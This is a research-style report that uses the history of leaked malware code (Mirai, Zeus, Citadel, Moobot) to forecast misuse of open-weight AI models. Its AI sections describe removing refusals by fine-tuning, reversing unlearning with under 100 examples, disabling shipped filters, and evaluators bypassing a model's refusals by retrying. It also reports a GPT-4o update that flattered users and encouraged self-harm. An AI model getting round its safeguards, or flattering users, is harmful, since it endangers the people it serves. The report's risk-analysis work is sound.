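# Predicting misuse of open-weight AI models from what happened after malware source code leaked

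## Leaked malware, open-weight models and why they are compared

Malware is software that harms the owners of the computers it runs on, such as by stealing their passwords or encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. Its authors usually keep the code secret because they make money from it, but it sometimes leaks when a rival steals it, a buyer passes it on, or the author posts it on a forum. Other people then build their own malware from it. Intel 471's *Source code leaks a key cog in malware development life cycle* (2022) describes this pattern in several leaks, including those of Zeus, a program for robbing bank accounts whose code became public in 2011, and Mirai, which hijacks internet-connected devices and whose code became public in 2016.

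An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released such models. Some can help with hacking, and people who download them can remove the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. The history of their misuse is still short. Leaked malware has a history of well over a decade, which might help forecast how open-weight models will be misused.

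### Source code, compiled programs and builders

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into machine code, which a computer can run. The translation discards most of what makes source code readable, including comments, variable names and much of the structure.

Victims and antivirus companies normally have only the compiled program. They can run it, and a decompiler, which works backwards from machine code, can produce something resembling the original source code. An analyst can learn a good deal from that about how the program behaves, but changing the program is much slower. A ransomware sample from a hospital's server also contains the original gang's key and ransom note, so a thief who reused it unchanged would be collecting money for that gang.

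A source code leak occurs when a program's human-readable code becomes public, by whatever route. Anyone who obtains the code can change any part of it and compile a new version. A separate version developed from a copy is called a fork. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, says that ransomware code is complex and often written by skilled technicians, but that people with minimal programming knowledge can modify it and compile their own variants. That is believable for a new name or ransom note, but a new encryption method still takes a programmer.

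A builder is a program that produces ready-to-use copies of a malware family from a settings form. Its user does not see the source code or need a compiler. After the builder for the LockBit ransomware leaked in 2022, Hammond, a researcher at the security firm Huntress, said that "anyone with this utility can start a full-fledged ransomware operation", as quoted in The Record's *Experts fear LockBit spread after ransomware builder leaked*. He meant the software side. A builder's user still has to get into a victim's network and cannot add functions the form does not offer.

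Plenty of malware source code is in circulation. *The MalSource Dataset* (2018) covers 456 samples from 1975 to 2016, which took two years to collect. *MASCOT* (2025) covers 6,032 Windows specimens from GitHub, the code-sharing site. Many are variants of earlier malware, and the paper traces individual functions from one program to the next. The two projects collected samples differently, so the difference in their totals is a poor measure of growth. A specimen's presence on GitHub also doesn't prove that anyone used it in an attack.

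### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. The developer sets the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly against examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending for free. Most releases leave out the training data and training code, so "open-weight" describes them better than "open source".

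Weights are about as unreadable as a compiled program. No line in the file makes the model refuse to write ransomware, so nobody can find it and edit it out. But weights are easy to change by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills. The person doing it does not need to know what the individual numbers do. People fine-tune models to draft legal documents, take medical notes or handle a minority language. The same method can produce an uncensored model, which is an open-weight model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

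Developers who keep their weights private let customers send requests over the internet, and some also offer fine-tuning as a service on their own terms. They can build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. They can also add safeguards around the model by filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts, checking identities and banning users.

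The safeguards around a model no longer apply once someone downloads it. Monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable it.

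A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals until somebody changes the weights. Researchers have developed "unlearning" techniques to make models resist harmful modification, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. Users can sometimes get past refusals without changing the weights. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying the same tasks a few times.

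Filtering the training data withstands harmful fine-tuning better than defences added after training, because the fine-tuning then has to supply knowledge that the model never had. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering can be ten times as effective. It seems to work best for whole fields of science. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list filtering for hacking as an open question. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to make safeguards laborious to remove.

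### What the two releases have in common

Leaks of malware source code and releases of open-weight models are compared because both are irreversible, and the released material is easy to copy, open to modification and outside its author's control.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a file from their own sites, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant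 barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere.

Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to fix flaws in every copy. They can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. A malware author likewise cannot fix copies of leaked code.

None of the four properties depends on whether the author agreed to the release or on what the software or model is for. Malware code often leaks against its author's wishes, whereas companies publish weights on purpose, and as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Ransomware has one use, while a language model has thousands, most of them harmless. Stated this way, the comparison is about how copies spread and change after release, and it does not establish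 that the harm will be of the same size.

### Five stages from release to harm

"Misuse follows release" is too loose a prediction to check. A derivative of leaked code or of a released model can pass through five stages, and they look like this on each side:

| Stage | Leaked malware | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | People download the code and post it elsewhere | People download the weights and post them elsewhere |
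| Modification | Someone changes the name, the settings or the code itself | Someone fine-tunes the model, perhaps to remove its refusals |
| Packaging | Someone sells or rents it as a commodity kit, with a control panel, instructions and often support | Someone compresses the model to run on ordinary hardware and republishes it, or sells access to it |
| Capability upgrade | The derivative does something the original could not do, such as breaking in through a new flaw | The derivative performs a task that the original could not perform even without its refusals |
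| Harmful use | Someone uses the derivative against real victims | Someone uses the derivative against real victims |

Redistribution means republishing a modified model under another account or on another site. Its nearest counterpart in malware is the commodity kit, but kits differ in that their buyers could not have written the malware themselves. A capability upgrade to malware is often an added exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not allow.

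A derivative can skip stages. Someone with a leaked builder can go straight from copying to harmful use, and many modified copies never harm anyone. The stages also require different levels of skill. Anyone with a hard disk can make a copy, but a capability upgrade may take a programmer as good as the original author. Each stage also has its own lag, which is the time from the release to a stated later event such as the first kit or the first serious attack. The malware record could therefore predict one stage well and another badly, so the prediction needs a separate test at each stage.

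Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This is good evidence of modification on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many of those models anyone has used in a crime. The count would include a model modified by a hobbyist who dislikes refusals as well as one modified by a fraudster.

### The older debate about publishing dangerous knowledge

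Locksmiths, virologists and software engineers have long argued over whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. The argument extended to language models in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions of its text generator, GPT-2, for fear that people would mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the software's maker before the public. OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a generator of fake news, on the grounds that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

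Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that arguments from computer security do not automatically apply to AI. They agreed that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, but attributed this to features specific to software. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, where a centrifuge blueprint is no help to someone designing a bunker.

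The paper's framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which the paper calls counterfactual possession. (Arguments about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools, depend on much the same question.) It also depends on whether attackers can absorb and apply what they read, or would need money and skills that they lack. Both factors apply to defenders too. The help to defenders also depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and what it costs to spread it.

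Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, which cannot be patched. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and people will go on recognising each other by voice. Detectors are a partial answer at best, because attackers can train their systems to evade them, and screening telephone calls for fake voices might require surveillance of everybody's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe did not weigh the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion does not settle whether to publish. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied the argument to the release of models themselves and also found that it tends to favour attackers, again warning that outcomes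 are hard to predict.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the people who gain most from a release are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to have produced it themselves. Who falls into that zone depends on what is released. Code mainly helps people of lower ability, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. By the same reasoning, leaked malware source code should matter most to middling programmers, and a leaked builder to people who cannot program at all. Defenders gain something from a leak too. Intel 471 describes researchers studying the code of the Conti ransomware gang to prepare for future attacks. But defenders often have compiled samples already, so the source code probably helps them less than it helps a newcomer.

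The pessimistic conclusion fits hacking less well, because the target is again software, which defenders can patch if they have time. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 performed like closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier on its hacking tests, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the gap as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed systems. People disagree about how bad it would be to lose that time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes him as an example of exaggeration. Lambert thinks an accidental release of the Mythos weights would have looked "more like an acceleration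 than a step change in risk". He largely stood by this at the end of October, after weeks of critical vulnerability disclosures, but admitted that he was nervous about it and no expert on cyber security. He argues partly that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser still has to set up a page that uses it and get people to visit.

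## Mirai: how published code became many near-identical botnets

Mirai hijacked home routers, security cameras and video recorders and joined them into a botnet, a network of infected machines controlled by one operator. It appeared on 1 August 2016, and one of its authors published the source code on 30 September. By the end of February 2017, researchers had found 33 sets of control servers that shared no names or addresses with one another. The case is unusually well documented because court papers record the author's motives and monitoring equipment was already running before the first infection, so there are figures from before and after the release.

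### What Mirai did to household devices

Many household devices come with a factory username and password that their owners never change. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes how Mirai used these logins to spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for ones that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the device sent the address and password to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The new copy shut down rival malware and the login service it had come through, then began searching for more devices to infect. Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the password, so the device could be infected again.

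The operator used these devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with so much traffic that ordinary users cannot reach it. On 21 September 2016, Mirai hit security journalist Brian Krebs's website with 623 gigabits per second of traffic, 35 times the average size of earlier attacks on the site.

Hardly any of this was new. BASHLITE, also called Gafgyt, had been guessing the default passwords of such devices since 2014, though it used a shorter password list and searched for devices more slowly. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) lists four earlier botnets of this type whose source code had leaked, beginning with Hydra in 2008. Free botnet code was therefore already available in September 2016. Mirai was more effective, and had infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. The marginal risk of the release is hard to estimate because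 some of the people who took up Mirai would otherwise have run BASHLITE.

### Why the author published it

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman created the Mirai botnet in the summer and autumn of 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* (2017). All three were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty. Jha and White ran a company that sold protection against DDoS attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that they would attack an organisation, then either demand money to stop or try to sell it their services. Their main targets were servers for online games, especially Minecraft.

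Jha posted the code on Hackforums under the name Anna-senpai. In the post, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2016), he wrote that he had made his money and that too many people were now looking at these devices. Internet providers had begun cleaning up after the attack on Krebs, and he was getting about 300,000 bots, down from 380,000. According to his plea agreement, quoted in *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks* (Kerner, 2017), he also published the code "to create plausible deniability" in case the police found it on his computers, since having a copy would prove little once anyone could download one.

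The two reasons could both be true, but the second is probably closer to the truth, because Jha also erased the virtual machine he had used to control the botnet. He wasn't retiring, since between December 2016 and February 2017 he and Norman infected over 100,000 more devices, mostly in the United States, and used them to generate fake clicks on advertisements.

### The first five months

A few days after the release, Dale Drew, chief security officer of the telecoms company Level 3, told Fortune (2016) that it would "undoubtedly enable a surge in botnet operators" and in infected devices. He was right about the operators. Within days several Mirai botnets were competing for the same devices, and dozens of copycats followed, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

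The evidence on infected devices is more mixed. Level 3 counted 213,000 bots before the release and 493,000 by mid-October. The company attributed the additional 280,000 to "multiple new Mirai botnets" (quoted in Karas, 2016, *Hacked DVRs Surge To 400,000*). According to Computerworld, Level 3 got these figures by recording which internet addresses contacted control servers it knew about.

Antonakakis and colleagues instead monitored a block of 4.7 million internet addresses and recorded all traffic sent to it. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because a number in each one that is normally random always matched the address it was sent to. The researchers counted the devices probing at the start of each hour, because internet providers often give a device a new address, and adding up addresses over several weeks would count the same device more than once. They saw Mirai probes from 55.4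 million addresses in seven months, but the botnets never contained more than about 600,000 devices at one time.

The hourly count of devices infected with Mirai was 200,000 to 300,000 in September and jumped to 600,000 at the end of November. The October doubling in Level 3's count may be partly due to devices changing addresses, or to the company finding more control servers. Both sources fit a simpler account of the first few weeks, in which many new operators divided up a limited supply of devices with bad passwords.

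The most famous attack came on 21 October, three weeks after the release, and hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the websites of Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and others. Those sites became unreachable or unreliable for several hours. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* (2020), the attackers were a person under 18 and others, who wanted to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline. Sony put its loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue. The attack commands fit that motive, because Antonakakis and colleagues found that the targeted Dyn addresses served PlayStation and that the same botnet attacked Xbox Live and game-hosting companies on the same day.

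The attackers were young but had been running botnets since about 2015. Court documents date their work on the Mirai variant to September and October 2016, so they may have started before Jha published the code.

On 31 October a different botnet began attacking Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company. Lonestar had received 616 attacks by February, more than any other victim.

On 26 November, eight weeks after the release, Mirai botnets began using an exploit against home routers. It used a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage routers remotely, so it didn't need to guess a password. Infections spread to European networks that Mirai had barely touched before, producing the peak of 600,000 infected devices. Almost a million Deutsche Telekom customers lost their internet service, apparently because the attack knocked their routers offline without infecting them. Deutsche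 Telekom could update its customers' routers automatically and did so quickly. By 10 December the European networks had dropped back down the list of most-infected networks, and by late February 2017 only about 100,000 infected devices remained worldwide.

### How the researchers separated rival operators

All these botnets ran much the same program, so Antonakakis and colleagues had to tell them apart by their control servers. They collected 1,028 samples of Mirai, some from decoy devices they had set up to be infected and the rest from Akamai, an internet company, and VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files. The samples contained 67 domain names of control servers. The researchers looked up which internet addresses each name had pointed to, then which other names had pointed to those addresses, and repeated this until they found no new names or addresses. This gave them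 33 unconnected clusters of servers, the largest with 112 domain names.

The researchers could not prove that each cluster had a different owner, but some operators were clearly rivals. Akamai ran a program that imitated an infected device and recorded the attack commands it received. Between September and February, it recorded commands for 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims. Of the 484 control servers that issued these commands, 47 were themselves targets of a Mirai attack.

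The researchers compared the clusters' sizes by measuring how often customers of one large American internet provider looked up each cluster's domain names. Jha's original botnet led in late September and early October, and two newer ones overtook it in mid-October. The cluster that attacked Dyn reached the highest peak, yet its samples showed no sign of technical development. Another cluster kept adding passwords and ranked 19th out of 33. The measure is rough because most infected devices were in South America and Asia, and an American provider saw only a fraction of the traffic. Still, the Dyn attack is a good example of copied code causing serious harm without a capability upgrade.

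### Renamed copies and upgraded versions

The password list was the easiest part of Mirai to change. Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 new lists between November 2016 and February 2017. A better list lets a botnet infect more devices, but making one takes no more skill than editing a settings file, so a new list doesn't count as a capability upgrade in this report.

Operators also replaced the word "MIRAI", which the program used during infection, with words of their own such as SORA, MASUTA or JOSHO. Security companies began using these words as the names of variants. In *Tracking Mirai variants*, Liu and Wang (2018), of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, considered this a poor way to classify them. They analysed over 32,000 samples collected up to May 2018, using features that an operator was less likely to change just for appearance. These included the key that scrambled the program's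 settings, for which there were only 256 effective values, and the set of attack types that the bot could carry out. Samples named JOSHO, OWARI and Cult had the same key, very similar settings and the same control server, so they probably came from the same author or authors.

Later that year, Liu and Wang (2018), in *How many Mirai variants are there?*, applied the method to 21,108 samples. They found 116 names, 49 keys and 206 different sets of attack types, so the number of variants depended on which of these one counted. Anyone counting uncensored models faces the same difficulty. One group of 9,087 samples, 43% of the total, had the same key, and their settings were nearly the same in number and length. Those samples had 19 different names and used 1,669 control servers.

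Some of the people running these copies may have been victims of a back door themselves. Liu and Wang found OWARI samples with 12 different control servers that all fetched files from a single download server. Either one group ran all 12 control servers, or OWARI's author left a back door in the code he gave to others.

A smaller number of derivatives added ways to break into devices that the published program lacked. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported several of these derivatives. The table lists some examples, with dates, alongside the renamed copies.

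| Date | Derivative | What was different | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The botnet that attacked Dyn | Its own control servers | Copy |
| November 2016 to February 2017 | Versions with 48 new password lists | Passwords | Copy |
| November 2016 | The botnets that attacked home routers | An exploit for a remote-management flaw | Capability upgrade |
| October 2017 to October 2018 | The 9,087 samples under 19 names | Names, servers and key | Copy |
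| By May 2018 | WICKED | Several exploits for household devices | Capability upgrade |
| September 2018 | A variant found by Unit 42 | An exploit for Apache Struts, software for business websites | Capability upgrade |

The Struts variant extended Mirai's reach beyond household devices to companies' servers, but it used an old flaw. Unit 42 noted that the same flaw was associated with the 2017 data breach at Equifax, the American credit agency. A later variant had eight exploits new to Mirai, for products including wireless presentation systems and smart home controllers. Unit 42 also observed that Mirai variants had used more and more publicly available exploits since the end of 2017. So the people who upgraded Mirai were often combining its published code with exploits that others had published. This takes some programming, but much less than discovering a new flaw.

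The same people sometimes did both kinds of work. Avast, another security company, said the creator of OWARI and SORA was also known as Wicked, and Liu and Wang found that WICKED and OWARI samples shared a server. The long list of names probably overstates how many people were developing Mirai.

### Code, guides and the position in 2025

The developers of several variants, including MASUTA, OWARI, SORA and OMNI, published their own code in turn, which gave newcomers a choice of versions to start from. Avast found a directory that held the source code of several Mirai variants, along with compilers and tutorials on compiling it.

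By 2025 this sharing had become routine. In *Tracking the IoT Botnet's Bloodline*, Jeon, Kim and Lim (2025) describe forums and Telegram channels that supply source code with build scripts, guides to setting up a control server and lists of vulnerable devices. They think people with limited technical skill can assemble a working botnet from these materials. They also say most current DDoS botnets take their code from Mirai or Gafgyt, or at least keep the same design.

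Most of their paper is about a bot they found in January 2025 and say had infected over a million devices. It descends from Gafgyt, not Mirai, so it is a parallel case. The researchers, from the South Korean company SANDS Lab, traced the bot back through earlier versions called Rebirth and Demon by using software to decompile samples and compare them function by function. They then checked the sequence against dated posts by the developer, who had advertised on Telegram, Instagram and YouTube. He published the code of the first Demon version in September 2018, and a sample appeared on VirusTotal less than four weeks later. He and his partners later rented out DDoS attacks, and in November 2022 he announced that he was selling all the code.

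Jeon and colleagues conclude that somebody else is now using it, partly because the bot's control server displayed an error page in Chinese, whereas the original group worked mainly in English and Turkish. An error page is weak evidence of who runs a server, but the sale makes a new owner fairly likely. The 2025 bot can also do less than some of its ancestors, since it cannot spread by itself and accepts only six commands. The researchers suggest that its developer may have removed the spreading function to control where the bot went, or may have been unable to make the function work. If their infection figure is right, a derivative can lose functions and still infect a great many devices.

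### What arrests and takedowns changed

The police identified many of the people behind the early attacks. Mirai's three authors pleaded guilty in December 2017. A German court gave Daniel Kaye, a British man, a suspended sentence for the attack that hit Deutsche Telekom's customers. The young man who attacked Dyn pleaded guilty in 2020.

These cases stopped particular people but had no visible effect on the copying. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the guilty pleas of Mirai's creators, it acknowledged that other criminals had been using Mirai variants ever since Jha's post. Of the 21,108 samples in Liu and Wang's later collection, 17,990 first appeared in 2018, after those pleas. One operator can compile hundreds of samples, so the count is a poor measure of how many devices were infected, but it does show that people were still producing new versions in large numbers.

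Infections fell when somebody fixed or blocked the devices. Most of the decline happened before the first arrest on Antonakakis and colleagues' timeline, which came on 23 February 2017, five days before their measurements ended. The decline was concentrated in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia had the most infected devices in September 2016, and by February that number had fallen by 98.5%, which suggests that the company took action.

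The history of Moobot, a Mirai derivative that researchers first saw in 2019, shows that takedowns have a similar limit. Criminals ran Moobot, but the Russian intelligence hackers known as APT28 also used it to put their own malware on routers that still had default passwords. In February 2024, American authorities got a court's permission to act on the infected routers. The FBI deleted the malicious files and changed the routers' firewall rules to temporarily block remote access, according to Antipov (2026), *Исходный код Moobot оказался в открытом доступе из-за ошибки в настройке сервера*.

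On 30 July 2026, a badly configured server publicly exposed Moobot's source code. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (2026), published in August by the internet-scanning company Censys, reported the find. Censys also found a Chinese-language tutorial on building Moobot, stored alongside it, and took this as a sign that several parties may already have had copies of the code. The code included a function, absent from the original Mirai, for downloading and running other programs on infected devices. This function was disabled in the exposed version, but Censys thinks it is the most likely explanation for how APT28 had installed its own malware.

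The same server held a control panel where customers could order DDoS attacks. The panel had 16 accounts, and six customers had launched 32 attacks on the day Censys collected the files. It sent the traffic for these attacks from its own server rather than through Moobot. Throughout August 2026, two and a half years after the FBI had cleaned the routers, Censys also watched a Moobot control server in Amsterdam order over 500 short attacks.

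## Zeus and leaked builders: how code became kits for sale

Most people who copied Mirai used it to run their own botnets. Zeus's author was already selling it as a commodity kit before its source code leaked, and buyers used it to rob bank accounts. After the code became public in May 2011, other people built rival kits from it. Some of these sold for thousands of dollars, although the leaked code was free.

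Zeus recorded what the owner of an infected computer typed and added fields to web forms, so someone logging in to a bank might see a request for an extra password or PIN on the bank's otherwise genuine page. *Zeus Source Code Leak Means Even More Banking Malware* (Rashid, 2011) puts the price of the kit at roughly $5,000. A single-user licence with every feature cost up to $10,000 in late 2010.

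### How the price of the Zeus code fell to nothing

In October 2010, criminal forums were full of rumours that Zeus's developer, known as Slavik, was giving up the business. Krebs on Security's *SpyEye v ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010) reported that he had passed the source code to the developer of SpyEye, a competing kit. As a condition of the handover, the new owner had to keep supporting Slavik's existing customers, who were numerous and needed a lot of attention, according to Krebs on Security (2011).

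By February 2011 somebody else was offering the source code on a crime forum. Aviv Raff of the security company Seculert thought it could fetch at least ten times the price of a licence, because the buyer could sell licences to others and keep developing the program. Trusteer, another security company, saw an asking price of $100,000 early that month. It fell to $5,000 within a few weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zeus source code*. The fall isn't surprising, because anyone who bought the code could sell an identical copy the next day and compete with the seller.

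On 9 May, Peter Kruse of the Danish security firm CSIS reported that several forums were giving away the complete code. He had compiled it and found that it worked. Kevin Stevens of Trend Micro told Rashid that various groups had been passing it around for more than a month by then. Measuring the lag from May therefore makes the code's first users look slower than they were.

Several researchers expected the Zeus leak to bring a wave of new malware, since a junior programmer could now copy whatever parts of the code he wanted. Nine months later, Dark Reading's *Citadel Malware Brings Service To Cybercrime* (2012) reported that relatively few variants had appeared. Vikram Thakur of Symantec said that few criminals had the technical ability to develop the code further.

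### Ice IX sold a nearly unchanged Zeus

Ice IX was the first kit that researchers traced to the leaked code. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported it on its research site, Securelist, on 23 August 2011, three and a half months after the code became freely available. But according to that report, *Ice IX, the first crimeware based on the leaked ZeuS sources*, the kit had been in circulation since the beginning of the year. If that is right, its author must have got the code while it was still changing hands privately.

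Ice IX came in two versions. For $600 a buyer got a bot that could contact only one fixed control server, and for $1,800 a bot without that restriction. The author advertised substantial improvements over Zeus, including ways around firewalls and antivirus software. A Kaspersky analyst compared samples of the cheaper version with the leaked code and found these differences:

- The bot stole saved email passwords. Slavik's source code already contained this function, but he had switched it off.
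- A window that displayed information about the bot was gone.
- Four punctuation marks in the settings file had become letters.
- The program read the Windows registry, where Windows stores its settings, in a slightly different way. This might have been a deliberate attempt to avoid detection or a side effect of compiling the code again.
- The bot had to send a specially formed request before it could download its settings. This was supposed to frustrate Zeus Tracker, a website that monitored Zeus servers, but the analyst thought it would cost a researcher an extra half hour at most.

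Securelist's *Ice IX* gave the verdict "fraud, plain and simple". Kaspersky could not get the $1,800 version, possibly because nobody had bought it, so the verdict rests on the cheaper one. None of the differences is a capability upgrade, since even the email theft was in the code that anyone could download.

Other people took only the parts of Zeus they wanted. In the same week, Trusteer reported that Ramnit, a worm that had been spreading since January 2010, now contained some Zeus code. Ramnit had accounted for 17.3% of the malicious software that Symantec detected in July, according to eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild*.

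### Citadel sold support along with the code

Seculert first saw Citadel on 17 December 2011, seven months after the Zeus code became freely available. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the basic package, a builder and a control panel, cost $2,399 plus $125 a month. A buyer would therefore pay $3,899 in the first year for a program based on Zeus, whose code could be downloaded for free.

Citadel's developers advertised support as the reason to buy their kit. Without it, they wrote, malware becomes "a piece of junk on your hard drive". They complained that other authors ignored customers' messages, issued updates only every three months or vanished. Citadel's buyers got access to an online store with a ticket system, where they could report faults and follow the repairs. They could also propose new functions, vote on others' proposals and say what they would pay. If the developers approved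 a proposal, the customers who wanted it could pay half the price as a deposit, and work began.

A customer let Brian Krebs look around the store, and Krebs on Security (2012) described nine proposals then open to votes. One was for a tool to search a victim's computer for particular files. Another was for a tool to remove other criminals' malware, which could interfere with Citadel. The help desk was open from 10:00 to 00:30 on weekdays and closed at weekends.

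Seculert counted at least five new versions of Citadel in less than eight weeks, whereas new versions of Zeus had each taken between one month and several months. Customers contributed some of the new modules. By February 2012, criminals were running more than 20 Citadel botnets, and The Register (2012) reported that several of them had each infected over 100,000 machines.

Frequent updates were worth paying for because antivirus companies kept learning to recognise the malware. Citadel's customers could pay $395 to join a service that altered their copies to avoid the latest antivirus signatures, plus $15 for each update. Someone with a free copy of the 2011 code had to make those changes themselves or find someone else to do it.

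Citadel also added functions to record video of a victim's screen, steal passwords typed into Google Chrome, and block the victim from reaching security companies' websites. Rahimian, Ziarati and colleagues (2014), in *On the Reverse Engineering of the Citadel Botnet*, compared compiled copies of Zeus and Citadel to measure how much of Citadel was new. They translated both programs into assembly language, a readable form of machine code, and searched for matching stretches of instructions. About 93% of the Zeus code reappeared in Citadel, where it made up about 67% of the program.

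These percentages are less precise than they look because they divide the number of matching 15-instruction fragments, 526, by the number of functions in each program, and a fragment is not the same as a function. Still, Citadel was evidently an extension of Zeus, not a rewrite. In February 2012, Thakur estimated that half of Citadel resembled Zeus and expected the share to fall to 30% within a year. Rahimian and colleagues found a share well above 30% in a version that Dell SecureWorks (2012) dates to October 2012, though Thakur may have been measuring something different.

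The quality of the additions was mixed. Citadel's developers had strengthened the encryption that protected the bot's settings, but Rahimian and colleagues thought the way they combined ciphers showed a lack of competence in cryptography. Even so, Rahimian and colleagues put the thefts carried out with the kit at over $500 million. In June 2013 Microsoft and the FBI disrupted more than 1,400 Citadel botnets, which freed at least 1.25 million computers, according to a preliminary Microsoft estimate quoted by Krebs on Security (2013).

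### What criminals went on paying for

Citadel's developers started turning new customers away in mid-2012. According to Silicon UK's *Citadel Crime Malware To Disappear From Open Market*, only existing customers could get upgrades after version 1.3.4.5, and new buyers needed an existing customer to vouch for them. By December, Citadel was off the commercial market.

The effect of Citadel's withdrawal is the best evidence that the code itself was no longer scarce. The Zeus source code had been free for a year and a half, so in principle nobody needed Citadel. Yet its withdrawal caused what the security company RSA called a "dry spell" for lower-ranking criminals (Doyle, 2013, *New banking Trojan emerges*). They wanted a maintained product and could not make one out of the free code.

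Prices point the same way:

| Date | What was on offer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010 | Zeus licence for one user, with every feature | Up to $10,000 |
| Early February 2011 | Zeus source code | $100,000 |
| A few weeks later | Zeus source code | $5,000 |
| May 2011 | Zeus source code | Free |
| August 2011 | Ice IX, based on that code | $600 or $1,800 |
| January 2012 | Citadel, based on that code | $2,399, plus $125 a month |
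| July 2015 | Version 3 of ZeusVM, a later Zeus-based kit | $5,000 |
| July 2015 | Version 2 of ZeusVM, after its builder leaked | Free |

The asking prices for Ice IX don't show that anyone paid them. Citadel is the stronger case because it demonstrably had customers.

KINS was the next candidate to fill the gap. RSA presented it in July 2013 as a new commercial product, but the Dutch security firm Fox-IT had been following it since January 2012. Fox-IT's *Analysis of the KINS malware* (2013) describes KINS as fully based on the leaked Zeus code. A single group had used it privately against banks in Germany and the Netherlands since at least December 2011, and began selling it only in 2013. Fox-IT found the additions to Zeus interesting but "far from ground breaking". Some buyers soon moved to another Zeus-based kit, probably because KINS hadn't lived up to its advertising.

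The source code of KINS, a kit built from leaked Zeus code, was itself leaked in October 2013, after "being sold to just about everyone and their dog" (MalwareTech, *KINS Source Code Leaked*, 2013). It also included a component from the leaked code of Carberp, another banking malware.

At the low end of the market, criminals resold Zeus with little or no further development. Security Affairs describes a seller offering a modified, self-spreading Zeus for $160 to $180 as source code, or $80 to $100 as a compiled program. The compiled program was presumably cheaper because its buyer could not make and sell new versions. Symantec describes another seller whose version was several years out of date but came with user guides, a builder, a control panel and a promise of support.

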